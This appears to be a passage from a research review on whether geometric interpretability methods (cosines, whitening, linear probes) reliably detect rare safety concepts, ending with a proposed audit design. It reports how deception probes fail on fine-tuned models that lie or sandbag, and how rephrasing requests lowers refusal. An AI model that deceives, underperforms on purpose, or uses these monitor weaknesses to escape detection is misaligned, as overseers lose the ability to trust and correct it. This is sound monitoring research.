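An example illustrates what these findings imply for a concept that has few examples and barely changes the activations. Suppose the activations have 10 directions with a variance of 100 and 990 with a variance of 0.01. A faint concept shifts its examples by 0.5, or five standard deviations, along a low-variance direction. A second concept shifts its examples by 10, or one standard deviation, along a high-variance direction. An analyst estimates each concept's direction as the difference between the mean activations of 20 positive examples and a very large number of negative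 ones.

| | Faint concept, low-variance direction | Large concept, high-variance direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared shift relative to the squared distance between random tokens, raw | 0.01% | 5% |
| The same, whitened | 1.25% | 0.05% |
| AUROC of the detector, raw | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| AUROC of the detector, whitened | 0.98 | 0.54 |

Whitening turns a useless detector of the faint concept into a good one because it keeps sampling error in ten directions from overwhelming the signal. Most of Acharya and colleagues' word concepts lie in the low-variance tail. If rare safety concepts do too, measurements in the raw geometry could miss them almost completely. But whitening also ruins a fair detector of the concept in the high-variance direction, and it reverses which of the two concepts looks larger. An analyst with 20 examples rarely knows in advance whether a concept lies in a high-variance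 or low-variance direction.

The example also assumes that the analyst knows every variance exactly. Estimation errors matter most in low-variance directions, because whitening divides by their small standard deviations. If the estimated variance of one of these directions is a quarter of the true value, whitening makes the standard deviation of the noise along it twice what it would be with the true variance.

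Whitening may also distort measurements of size. Examples of a rare concept are likely to be unusual texts. If language models behave like the image encoders, these texts will have long whitened vectors for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as an odd format or topic. A large whitened distance or volume is therefore weak evidence about a rare concept unless equally unusual texts without the concept give smaller values.

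### The same function with different cosines

A change of coordinates can alter the cosines and distances between a network's hidden vectors without changing its predictions. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, then replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D, gives the same output but can greatly change the cosines between inputs.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect in two small image classifiers. The transformation left every prediction the same but changed the cosine between two inputs by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. In both networks, each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after had a Jaccard overlap (the number of neighbours in both sets divided by the number in at least one) of 0.72. Two sets of ten with that overlap share between eight and nine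 members, so about 16% of the neighbours changed, not 28% as Cain concludes.

In a transformer, this freedom depends on where the analyst reads the vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes the case of attention, which compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from others by their dot products. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose preserves these dot products, so the cosine between two keys can change while the model's function stays the same. Multiplying the queries and keys this way does not affect the activation vectors between layers, so it is not a reason to avoid measuring angles there. Some common position encodings reduce the freedom in queries and keys but do not remove it.

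Yao and colleagues also sort common measurements by the changes of coordinates that they survive:

| Change of coordinates | Measurements that stay the same |
| --- | --- |
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Exact rank; whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotation and uniform rescaling, plus a shift | Cosine between concept directions, participation ratio, effective rank, nearest neighbours by distance |
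| Rotation and a shift only | Distance, strength of a steering intervention, an SAE's reconstruction error |

A change of coordinates affects probes and steering vectors in opposite ways. If the first coordinate of every activation doubles, a steering vector (1, 1) must become (2, 1) to have the same effect, while a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores. Their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.8, although both work as before. A low cosine similarity between a probe and a steering vector for deception therefore does not by itself show that they correspond to different concepts.

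Full whitening with the activations' own covariance matrix Σ removes the dependence on the choice of coordinates. If the same invertible linear map is applied to u, v and the activations, Σ changes too and uᵀΣ⁻¹v stays the same. This invariance is a better argument for whitening than the right angles it produces. But the whitened cosine still depends on the text used to estimate Σ, and shrinking Σ toward the identity matrix brings back some dependence on the coordinates, because the identity matrix stays fixed when they change.

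Yao and colleagues accept that the angles between a trained model's vectors are facts about that model, because training produces one particular set of weights. They argue, however, that such angles support a more general claim only if they remain stable across separately trained models.

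## Whether the methods fail for safety-critical concepts

The case that geometric methods are unreliable for AI safety combines four premises:

1. Cosine similarity, spread, volume and related measures respond to token frequency and rogue dimensions as well as to meaning.
2. Safety-critical concepts are rare.
3. The methods that researchers use on these concepts rely on those measures.
4. The available corrections do not make the measures reliable.

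Each premise has some support, but the conclusion follows only if "rare" means the same thing in the second premise as in the evidence for the first. The best-documented failures of safety detectors also seem to have other causes.

### From ordinary words to safety concepts

Strong evidence shows that anisotropy and token frequency distort geometric measurements of ordinary words. In several models a few coordinates dominate cosine similarity, and in BERT and GPT-2 the vectors of common words spread more widely than those of rare ones. The evidence may not carry over to a concept like deception, whose examples can contain thousands of different words, most of them common. Frequency effects may then average out, unless the examples consistently use rarer words than the comparison texts do.

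A direct test would change how often a concept occurs in training and then measure how the model represents it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, did this for toxic language. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus a varying amount of text from 4chan, an internet forum with few restrictions on abuse. The 4chan text made up 0% to 25% of the data. They then trained a linear probe on each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) to separate toxic from harmless texts, using a set of 8,960 texts.

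On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic in the model with 4chan text and about 6 in the model without it.

The effect is small for such a large change in the data. Concept frequency may not be the cause, because the 4chan text also increased the word frequency of insults and exposed the model to more informal writing.

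Probe accuracy does not measure geometry either, but Li and colleagues did measure it in a tiny transformer that had to represent 12 features in 4 dimensions. They defined each feature's overlap as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's. Twelve directions cannot all be perpendicular in four dimensions, and the largest of these overlaps must be at least √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)) = 0.43. In the trained models, the overlap averaged about 0.8 for ordinary features. It was higher for features with little training data and fell towards that average as their data increased.

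If large models behave the same way, the direction for a rare concept will overlap more with the directions for other concepts, and steering along it will have more side effects. Li and colleagues did not measure overlap in Olmo-1B. The evidence that frequency affects measurements of deception, awareness of being evaluated and hazardous knowledge is still indirect. It comes from ordinary words and from facts like those Merullo and colleagues studied.

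### Four concepts and four kinds of rarity

The second premise is true of some safety concepts in some senses of "rare". Several entries in this table are judgements, because few researchers have published counts.

| Concept | Words for it | Topic in training data | Occurrence in deployment | Labelled examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | Common | Common, because developers add it | Depends on the users | Plentiful |
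| Deception | Common | Common | Rare | Plentiful for lies on instruction, scarce for other lies |
| Awareness of being evaluated | Common | Probably rare | Rare | Few, but easy to write |
| Hazardous technical knowledge | Often rare | Probably rare | Probably rare | Scarce and often wrong |

**Refusal** is the least rare of the four concepts. Refusals use common words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and developers deliberately train models to refuse. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety examples make up 10% of one set of fine-tuning data for the open model Tulu 3. Researchers can also collect more labelled refusals by sending a model harmful requests.

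Deception is a common topic in text, but deceptive behaviour is rare in use. For example, "calculator hacking" occurred in one ChatGPT turn in 2,800. Labelled lies are easy to produce by instruction, and Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, made about 5,000 test answers by telling models to lie or to be honest. But they point out that nobody has examples of the case that matters most, a highly capable model that lies strategically about its own goals. Even apparent examples can be mislabelled, since a model fine-tuned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise.

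**Awareness of being evaluated** can be described with common words such as "test", but few texts are likely to describe a language model noticing that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues seldom found explicit signs of this awareness in real conversations. Researchers can easily write pairs of prompts in which one looks like a test and the other doesn't, but confirming that the model interpreted each prompt as intended is harder.

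**Hazardous technical knowledge** may be rare in all four senses. Few documents describe dangerous procedures in detail, few users ask about them, and labelling them takes expertise. The labels can also be poor, as in *WMDP*, a multiple-choice benchmark of such knowledge. Cooney and colleagues checked it with a model that does not refuse such questions. The model flagged 20% of questions as having a wrong answer key, 8% as ambiguous or having several correct answers, and 2% as having no correct answer. Spot checks by hand found a similar error rate.

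Even among safety-critical concepts, a rare word can be made of common tokens. The fragments of a chemical name, for example, may each be common because they also appear in ordinary words. The studies of word frequency and spread therefore reveal little about such names, whose meaning the model has to assemble from several tokens.

"Rare" thus means different things in the four premises. The evidence that frequency distorts cosine similarity concerns rare *words*, and only hazardous knowledge clearly involves rare words. The main difficulty with deception is a shortage of the right labelled examples, which would remain even if no coordinate of the model distorted the measurements.

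### Which methods depend on the coordinates

Probes started as a way to find out what information a model's activations contain, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have adapted them into active safety monitors. Whether rogue dimensions affect a probe depends on how researchers fit it.

Suppose every activation vector h changes to Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a fixed vector. This is an invertible affine change of coordinates. It can move the whole cloud, mix coordinates together or stretch one of them into a rogue dimension. A linear classifier with weights w and offset b can compensate by changing to

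w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw

b′ = b − w·A⁻¹c

Its score for the changed vector is then

w′·(Ah + c) + b′ = w·h + w·A⁻¹c + b − w·A⁻¹c = w·h + b

which is the same as before. When training depends only on the scores and has a single best solution, the new classifier makes exactly the same predictions as the old one.

| Method | Effect of the change |
| --- | --- |
| Linear classifier with no penalty and a single best solution | Same predictions |
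| Regularised probe | Different, because the penalty depends on the length of w |
| Difference of means | Different, because its dot products change |
| Cosine comparison, clustering by distance | Different, because angles and distances change |
| Volume | Different, but the ratio of two volumes stays the same |

Regularisation penalises large weights in a probe. If the coordinate that contains the concept becomes ten times smaller, its weight must become ten times larger to have the same effect, and a squared penalty on that weight becomes 100 times larger. The probe may then rely on a noisier coordinate with larger values. Standardisation prevents this when the change only rescales individual coordinates, but not when it mixes them.

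If both concepts' point clouds extend in every dimension, the linear change A cannot alter which has the larger volume, because it multiplies both volumes by the absolute value of its determinant. The ranking can change if the concepts are compared by bounding radius, or by volume estimates that add a constant to each eigenvalue.

The guarantee for linear classifiers also fails when labelled examples are scarce. With 50 examples in 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, whatever the labels. There are infinitely many such boundaries, and training selects one, often by a rule that depends on distance. An unregularised probe for a concept with few examples is therefore as exposed to rogue dimensions as other methods.

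The guarantee also does not cover token frequency, because frequency affects different words differently instead of applying one affine change to every vector. A probe can still pick up a frequency difference between the classes.

Safety researchers mostly use methods that depend on the coordinates. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, uses a plain difference of means to detect harmful requests. Klerings and colleagues compare cosines with the average harmful and average benign request. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, train regularised probes for deception, but standardise the activations first. The third premise is therefore largely true of detectors, in that they use dot products, cosines or penalties. None of these three uses spread or volume, the measures that small samples distort most. Users can also check these detectors against labelled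 examples, which is much harder to do for a claim about how much space a concept takes up.

### What contrastive pairs cancel

Many safety studies build a direction from paired prompts. Write s for everything the two sides share, c for the effect of the concept, and f₊ and f₋ for the effects of the wording on each side. If these effects simply add up, the difference between the two activation vectors is

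(s + c + f₊) − (s + f₋) = c + (f₊ − f₋)

The shared part cancels, including any constant offset in a rogue dimension. The effect of the wording cancels only if it is the same on both sides of each pair or averages out across pairs.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used a careful version of this design in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). As Natarajan and colleagues describe it, each pair contains the same statement, such as one that begins "The blue whale is the", once with an instruction to pretend to be honest and once with an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns only from the statement's tokens, excluding the last five, so it cannot learn whether the statement turns out to be true. Token frequency at the positions it uses is identical under both instructions.

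But the instructions still differ, and attention carries information from them into the statement's activation vectors. Every pair uses the same two instructions, so adding more statements doesn't average out the effect of the instructions' wording. Suppose the concept shifts the activations by 3 in one direction and the wording shifts them by 4 in a perpendicular one. The estimated direction then has a cosine of 3/5 = 0.6 with the concept, however many statements the analyst uses. With 25 differently worded instruction pairs whose wording effects are unrelated, the average wording effect shrinks to about 4/√25 = 0.8, and the cosine rises to 0.97.

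Natarajan and colleagues found that the instructions matter far more than anything else in the design. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and measured how much of the variation in performance each choice explained:

| Choice | Share of variation explained |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction pair | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Set of training statements | 2.5% |
| Which tokens to use | 0.6% |

The result was similar in Llama 3.3 70B, where the instruction pair explained 71.0%. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. The same pattern would also appear if the probes picked up accidental features of the instructions, such as unusual words.

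Pairs of whole texts leave even more room for differences in wording. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues asked a language model to write high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, but the examples relied too much on particular words. The researchers therefore used a classifier based only on which words a text contains, and removed examples whose stakes were obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial". Detectors may depend on vocabulary even in deep layers. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), a small set of word-level features from early layers largely explained a toxicity probe's confidence. The rank correlation between predicted and actual confidence was above 0.66 at every layer and peaked at 0.86.

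### Why deception detectors fail

Apollo Research reported that its probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the method classifies each response by its average score. After they corrected this, detection on a role-playing dataset fell to 73.2%.

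The rarity of deception in deployment would make even that detector hard to use. If one turn in 2,800 is deceptive, 280,000 turns contain 100 deceptive ones. The detector catches 73 of them and raises about 2,800 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 39 is correct. Changing the coordinates would improve this ratio only if it made the detector more accurate.

Cooney and colleagues then tested the design on 13 fine-tuned models that hide something. Some, for example, believe the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. To make sure these denials were lies, the researchers kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the belief. The tests included 78 questions about gender, 50 about deliberately poor performance in mathematics, and 40 for each of four other behaviours that should lead to lies. They also included control questions the models should answer honestly.

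| Measure (median) | Lies on instruction | Lies from fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so 0.52 is close to chance. The AUROC of 0.75 indicates that the probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, but its threshold no longer separated them. The probe also did poorly without fine-tuning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.68 when the researchers instructed an ordinary model to conceal the user's gender. This kind of lie differs from those in the probe's training data, and that seems to be enough to make the probe fail.

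Natarajan and colleagues also found that a probe's results depend on the kind of lie. They compared a probe based on Apollo's instructions with 16 others whose instructions each described a specific kind of deception. This table covers five of their ten test sets.

| Test set | Dishonest examples | AUROC, general probe | AUROC, best specific probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing a user of something | 397 | 0.984 | 0.985 |
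| Writing disinformation | 94 | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie under challenge | 125 | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately poor performance | 127 | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 125 | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The last column is optimistic because the researchers chose the best probe after seeing the results. An AUROC of 0.374 is worse than chance, so the general probe tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than dishonest ones. In one example, the probe marked a truthful answer as deceptive when the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson. The probe also raised false alarms on fiction. Its direction may reflect playing a role more than lying.

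Rogue dimensions probably do not explain these failures, because Natarajan and colleagues standardised the activations. The activations also seem to contain the necessary information. When the researchers trained a probe on 80% of a test set and tested it on the rest, its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Some of that success may come from quirks of each dataset, but it suggests that the general probe learned the wrong direction from its training examples.

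A model may also encode a single concept in many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025) repeatedly found a direction that encodes deception, removed it and searched again. They found 20 such directions in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B. Two good deception detectors can therefore have a low cosine similarity. Their probes performed at chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70–80% accuracy in models with more than 7 billion. The failure in small models is probably not due to the topic's rarity, since people often write about deception.

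### Harmful requests and surface form

Detectors of harmful requests can look excellent on an easy test. In each of five models, Schwarz fitted a difference of means to the activations from 100 harmful and 100 ordinary requests. The broad test used 320 other harmful requests and 250 harmless ones. A harder test used 70 pairs of requests, with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic in each pair. As a control, Schwarz trained two classifiers on the text alone.

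| Detector | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, same-topic pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Words and word pairs | 0.976 | 0.535 |
| Short character sequences | 0.987 | 0.567 |

A detector could therefore pass the broad test using vocabulary alone. On the pairs, the difference of means still scored the harmful request above its partner 83–93% of the time, but scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well. With the thresholds from the original data, the detectors caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69–99% of the legitimate ones. They failed to distinguish a request's topic from what it asks for, which would happen even if every word were equally frequent.

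The grammatical form of a request also matters, though it affects refusal more clearly than the detection of harm. Klerings and colleagues rewrote 100 harmful requests in several grammatical forms and found that all 16 models they tested refused some forms much less reliably than commands. A probe for harmfulness, trained only on commands, was around 70% accurate on every form. It used centred activations and compared cosines, so at least one cosine-based measure was stable when the surface form changed. But 70% is only moderate when chance is 50%, and a probe this weak could miss some real changes.

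A sparse autoencoder feature for commands in Gemma 2 2B also influenced the model's refusal direction. Amplifying this feature made the model refuse every harmful request that it had previously answered, while amplifying random features by the same amount made it refuse only 18% of them. The refusal direction therefore responds to grammar as well as harm, so it is not a pure measure of harmfulness.

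Frequency in training is part of the cause. Between 59% and 87% of the prompts in three sets of post-training data were commands. Klerings and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B once on safety examples that were all commands and once on examples in varied grammatical forms. They counted a request as a failure if the model gave a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts. With the varied examples, the highest failure rate for any form fell from 85% to 23%, but the rate for commands rose from 0% to 23%.

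This experiment changes a frequency and measures a safety behaviour, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation. But it changes how often a grammatical form appears among the safety examples. Neither harm nor refusal was rare, so counting how often a concept occurs in training would not have revealed the problem.

### How much the corrections repair

Schwarz's results also bear on the fourth premise, because one comparison changes little except the method. The difference of means had lost 0.139 to 0.297 AUROC on the same-topic pairs relative to the broad test. A regularised logistic regression on standardised activations, with the same training requests and layers, raised the AUROC on those pairs by 0.015 to 0.097. Better handling of the coordinates may therefore recover part of the loss, but most of it remains. At their original thresholds, the logistic regression detectors blocked far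 fewer legitimate requests but missed many more harmful ones.

A whitened difference of means did much better on the same pairs, with an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 in three models. Schwarz had also changed the training data, prompt format and method of averaging over tokens, so whitening may explain only part of the improvement. The training data are another plausible cause, since the new set had 3,008 requests from 43 categories instead of 200 from two sources. Even so, the result contradicts a strong version of the fourth premise, because some combination of corrections and better examples can restore most of the ranking.

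Restricting probes to relevant directions may also help. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) derives a few main directions from a model's activations as it plays different characters. Probes for deception and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, generalised better across datasets when they used only these directions. All-but-the-top instead removes the main directions of variation and keeps the rest.

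A few examples from the setting where a detector will operate can help more than a correction. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe, trained on synthetic conversations, detected 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%. The test sets contained between 86 and 2,984 texts, half of them high-stakes. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target setting, 16 of them high-stakes, improved the probe's average AUROC. This result is encouraging for concepts that lack only labels, but it does not help with strategic deception by a capable model, because nobody has 16 confirmed examples of it.

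Some remedies for scarce data introduce a new bias against rare features. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety features in a reward model, which scores responses to guide the training of another model. Because safety data were scarce, they first trained their sparse autoencoder on 100 million tokens of general text. They then ranked each feature by

(a − r) / (a + r + C)

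where a is its total activation on the preferred responses, r is its total on the rejected ones, and C is the average of a + r over all features. The constant C keeps a feature that was active only once or twice from getting an extreme score by chance. But suppose C is 100. A common feature with totals of 600 and 200 scores 0.44, while a rare one with totals of 10 and 0 scores only 0.09, even though it was active only on preferred responses. Without C, the scores would be 0.5 and 1. If the rare feature marks an important hazard, the correction pushes it far down the list.

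The original argument is most plausible for hazardous technical knowledge, where the words, the topic and labeled examples can all be rare. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) trains probes on attacks in biology and on synthetic data in chemistry, using a different kind of activation for each field, whichever performed best. The overall score for either field could still be high if the probe failed on the rarest substances or procedures, since more familiar ones may supply most of the examples.

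## What a validation audit would need

Suppose an analyst has 120 texts about a hazardous laboratory procedure that few documents describe. The analyst computes a direction for the procedure as the difference of means between 60 of these texts and 5,000 texts about ordinary laboratory work, then tests it on the other 60. A detector using this direction flags all 60 test texts. An auditor has to find out whether token frequency, anisotropy or the small sample could have produced this result without a real concept direction.

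### Stating the claim

The claim "the model has a direction for this procedure" can mean several things, and the auditor should require the analyst to specify which one is meant. Each version of the claim should hold under different changes of coordinates.

| Claim | Changes that should not matter |
| --- | --- |
| Scores along the direction separate texts about the procedure from other texts | Any invertible linear map, plus a shift |
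| The procedure's activation vectors form an unusually compact cloud | Rotation, uniform rescaling and a shift |
| The model responds more to this direction than to others of equal length | Rotation, uniform rescaling and a shift |

The auditor should change the coordinates and then fit the detector again, because translating an already fitted detector into new coordinates always preserves its scores and so tests nothing. If raw activations give an AUROC of 0.55 and standardised ones give 0.98, as in the earlier example with a rogue dimension, the analyst has to state that the claim holds only in the standardised coordinates.

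The analyst should also commit to a layer, token position, correction and threshold before looking at the test texts. Someone who tries 32 layers, each with an independent 5% chance of a spurious success, has an 81% chance of at least one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons.

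### Controls and what they exclude

| Control | What the auditor does | False conclusion it excludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched harmless concepts | Repeats the measurement on harmless concepts that are equally rare | The hazard explains a result that any rare concept would give |
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the labels at random and repeats every step | The method found a concept, when it would "find" one in any grouping of the texts |
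| Random directions | Replaces the direction with random ones | This direction is special, when many others do as well |
| Matched null | Replaces the activations with artificial ones that have the same covariance | The cloud has a special shape, when its covariance explains the result |
| Untrained model | Fits the same detector to a network with random weights | Training produced the information, when the input words already contain it |
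| Equal-size subsamples | Cuts every comparison group to 60 texts | Two concepts differ, when only the sample sizes do |

Harmless concepts might include indigo dyeing or the tuning of church bells. The auditor collects 60 texts on each of 20 such concepts, with the same format and length as the hazardous texts, and measures all 21 clouds. *Dead Salmons* gives the usual formula for comparing one result with B control results:

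p = (1 + number of controls at least as extreme) / (B + 1)

If the hazardous concept's cloud is more compact than all 20 others, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If it ranks in the middle, its compactness is typical of concepts that rare.

Shuffling the labels catches a different error. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test for image classifiers. For example, an auditor could train a new network on medical scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation stays the same, it explained nothing about the link between scan and diagnosis. For a detector, the auditor only has to refit the direction on the shuffled labels. The comparison must use new texts, because in 4,096 dimensions a probe can usually separate 120 texts perfectly whatever their labels.

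Shuffling the labels doesn't expose a frequency confound, however. If the hazardous texts use rarer words than the comparison texts, shuffling breaks the label's link to word frequency as well as its link to the concept, so a detector of rare words would pass. To catch it, the auditor needs negative examples with the same vocabulary, such as texts that name the same substances for a legitimate purpose.

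A random direction drawn uniformly is a weak control because it has almost no component along any rogue dimension. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also draw directions from a normal distribution with the activations' own covariance, which they estimate from 100,000 tokens of web text. If one rogue dimension holds half the variance, about a third of such a direction's squared length lies along it on average. A concept direction that works only because it overlaps with the rogue dimension would have trouble beating these controls.

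One matched null may not be enough to test claims about the shape of a cloud of vectors. Besides their normally distributed null, Ahnouch and Elaachak built a second artificial copy of their image vectors that kept the real mean, covariance and distribution of whitened lengths but made length independent of direction. The correlation between length and alignment to the main axis was −0.45 in the real data and near 0 in both copies, so the link between length and direction was real. The correlation nearly vanished when they estimated the whitening on the same data they measured, so splitting the data mattered here too.

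### How rare is the concept?

The auditor must count how often each concept appears before matching concepts on frequency, and searching for names gives only a crude count. Templeton and colleagues searched for chemical elements by name and got false hits for "lead". *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in its counts from Dolma, an open training corpus, where terms such as "active voice" get high counts because their words are common English. Searches also miss other names for the same thing, so Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, added up the counts for all the variants of a country's name, such as "U.S.A." and "United States".

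A small amount of reading improves the count:

estimated passages = hits × precision / recall

Precision is the share of hits that concern the procedure, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the search finds. Suppose a search returns 2,000 hits, 40 of 100 sampled hits are relevant, and the search finds half of a separate collection of passages that experts know to be relevant. The estimated number of relevant passages is then 2,000 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 1,600.

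Counting at this scale is feasible when the training data are public. The search by Merullo and colleagues took 900 processors about a day. Existing search indexes need less computation, and their co-occurrence counts were only about 6% higher. The difference arises because the indexes count two terms as co-occurring anywhere in a document, even if training split the document into separate sequences. When the training data are secret, estimates from the model are often wrong by more than a factor of ten. In that case, an auditor could choose harmless concepts that range from very common to very rare. If the measurement hardly changes across that range, exact matching matters less.

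### Sample size

The analyst has 60 positive texts for fitting and 5,000 comparison texts, so any comparison of size or dimension should use many random subsamples of 60 comparison texts. The auditor should also plot the measurement against sample size. For the participation ratio, the earlier formula nd/(n + d) rearranges to

1/estimate ≈ 1/n + 1/true value

With 60 examples, an estimate of 46 implies a true value of about 200, an estimate of 58 implies about 1,700, and an estimate of 59 implies about 3,500. Near the limit of 60, an error of 1 in the estimate can therefore double the implied value.

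A similar calculation shows how far to trust the direction itself. The auditor splits the 60 positives at random into two halves, computes a direction from each, and repeats this many times. Let r be the average cosine between the two directions. If the errors in the two halves are independent, the direction from all 60 examples has a cosine with the true one of roughly

√(2r / (1 + r))

With the variances from the earlier example, r would be about 0.38, which implies a cosine of 0.74. This check doesn't require knowing the true direction, but it can't detect an error that both halves share. Sixty prompts from one template would therefore give a high r even if the template skewed the estimate.

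### A probe compared with untrained networks

*Dead Salmons* reports a test in which linear probes used BERT's average activation vector for a film review to predict whether the review was positive. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. Even random layers pass on information about which words are present, and a detector of hazardous texts could rely on that information too.

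In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) asked what a successful probe reveals about geometry. They generated 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two visual styles and tried to recover the positions of four people and two animals, 12 known quantities in all, from the activations of image networks.

A probe predicts the positions from the activations. Their main additional measure, reverse predictivity, instead predicts the activations from the positions. It gives the share of the activations' variance that the positions account for. Twelve quantities cannot account for more variance than the 12 highest-variance directions hold, so the researchers also divide by that ceiling. A third test fits the probe on one visual style and applies it to the other. For the image network DINOv3-B/16, they found:

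| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe, share of variation explained | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse predictivity as a share of the ceiling, one style | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Correlation of predicted and true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| The same, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The first three rows use the network's summary vector for the whole image, and the last two use an average over parts of the image. Training clearly adds structure, but the positions account for only about a third of the variance they could. A probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a concept is one of the main axes of a representation.

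The comparison with an untrained network also has to be fair. All the probes had a penalty on large weights, and a fixed penalty lowered the untrained network's score more because its activations varied less. With a penalty tuned by cross-validation, its score rose from 0.33 to 0.66. Anisotropy can have the opposite effect and make untrained networks score too high. On two other collections of images, untrained networks had higher reverse predictivity than trained ones, even though probes on the untrained networks were less accurate. The untrained networks' activations spread over so few directions that a handful of quantities could account for much of the variance.

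Reverse predictivity is nearly useless for the hazardous procedure. In activations with a total variance of 1,000, a concept with a squared length of 20 accounts for about 0.5% of the variance when half the texts express it, and 0.00002% when one in 100,000 does. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure underweights sparse and low-variance concepts, and recommend transfer tests for those. The auditor could fit the detector on scientific papers and test it on chat messages. Kutluozen and colleagues studied only image networks, but they expect their tests to work for language models too.

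### Planting a concept

The controls so far guard against false discoveries. To measure misses, the auditor also needs positive controls, which are concepts that appear in the training data at a known frequency. The auditor invents harmless procedures, writes texts about them, and mixes the texts into the training data at several rates. After training, the auditor runs the analyst's method on 60 labelled examples of each procedure and records how often it fails to find a usable direction.

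The design can separate the effect of rare tokens from the effect of rare concepts. Some planted procedures get an invented technical name, while others are described only in common words. If the method misses the named ones more often at the same concept frequency, token frequency is the likely reason. Each concept frequency needs many procedures, because each procedure counts as only one hit or miss. Even if the method finds all 20 procedures planted at one frequency, its true miss rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

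Experiments have come close to this design without carrying it out. Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens. Sentences comparing two countries' areas made up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of those tokens. The models learned to compare areas at the two higher rates. At 0.01%, or about 110,000 tokens, they did not learn to, and ended up choosing a country by its position in the question. So a planted skill can fail to form below some density. But the experiment measured only the models' answers, not directions, and a model might represent facts about area without using them.

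*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) planted an invented hierarchy of concepts in the continued training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. Four of every 32 training sequences contained the invented facts. The paper does not calibrate this rate to natural text, and no rare concept would appear that often. The earlier experiment with 4chan text did measure probes for toxicity, but it varied the writing style along with the concept.

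With small models, it is also unclear whether to match a concept's rate in the training data or its total number of mentions. A concept that accounts for one token in 10 million would appear 110 times in a corpus of 1.1 billion tokens, but 200,000 times in one of 2 trillion. Merullo and colleagues found that linear relations formed at about the same number of co-occurrences early and late in training, which suggests matching the number of mentions instead of the rate. Nobody has established that this holds for a concept like a laboratory procedure.

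Researchers have also planted known features in artificial activations, which takes far fewer resources. Korznikov and colleagues combined 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with frequencies from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 316,000, and trained four kinds of SAE on the resulting activations. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Rarity explains TopK's misses well, since it recovered 99.9% when all directions were equally frequent. Rarity cannot fully explain the other three's misses, because they also failed when frequencies were equal.

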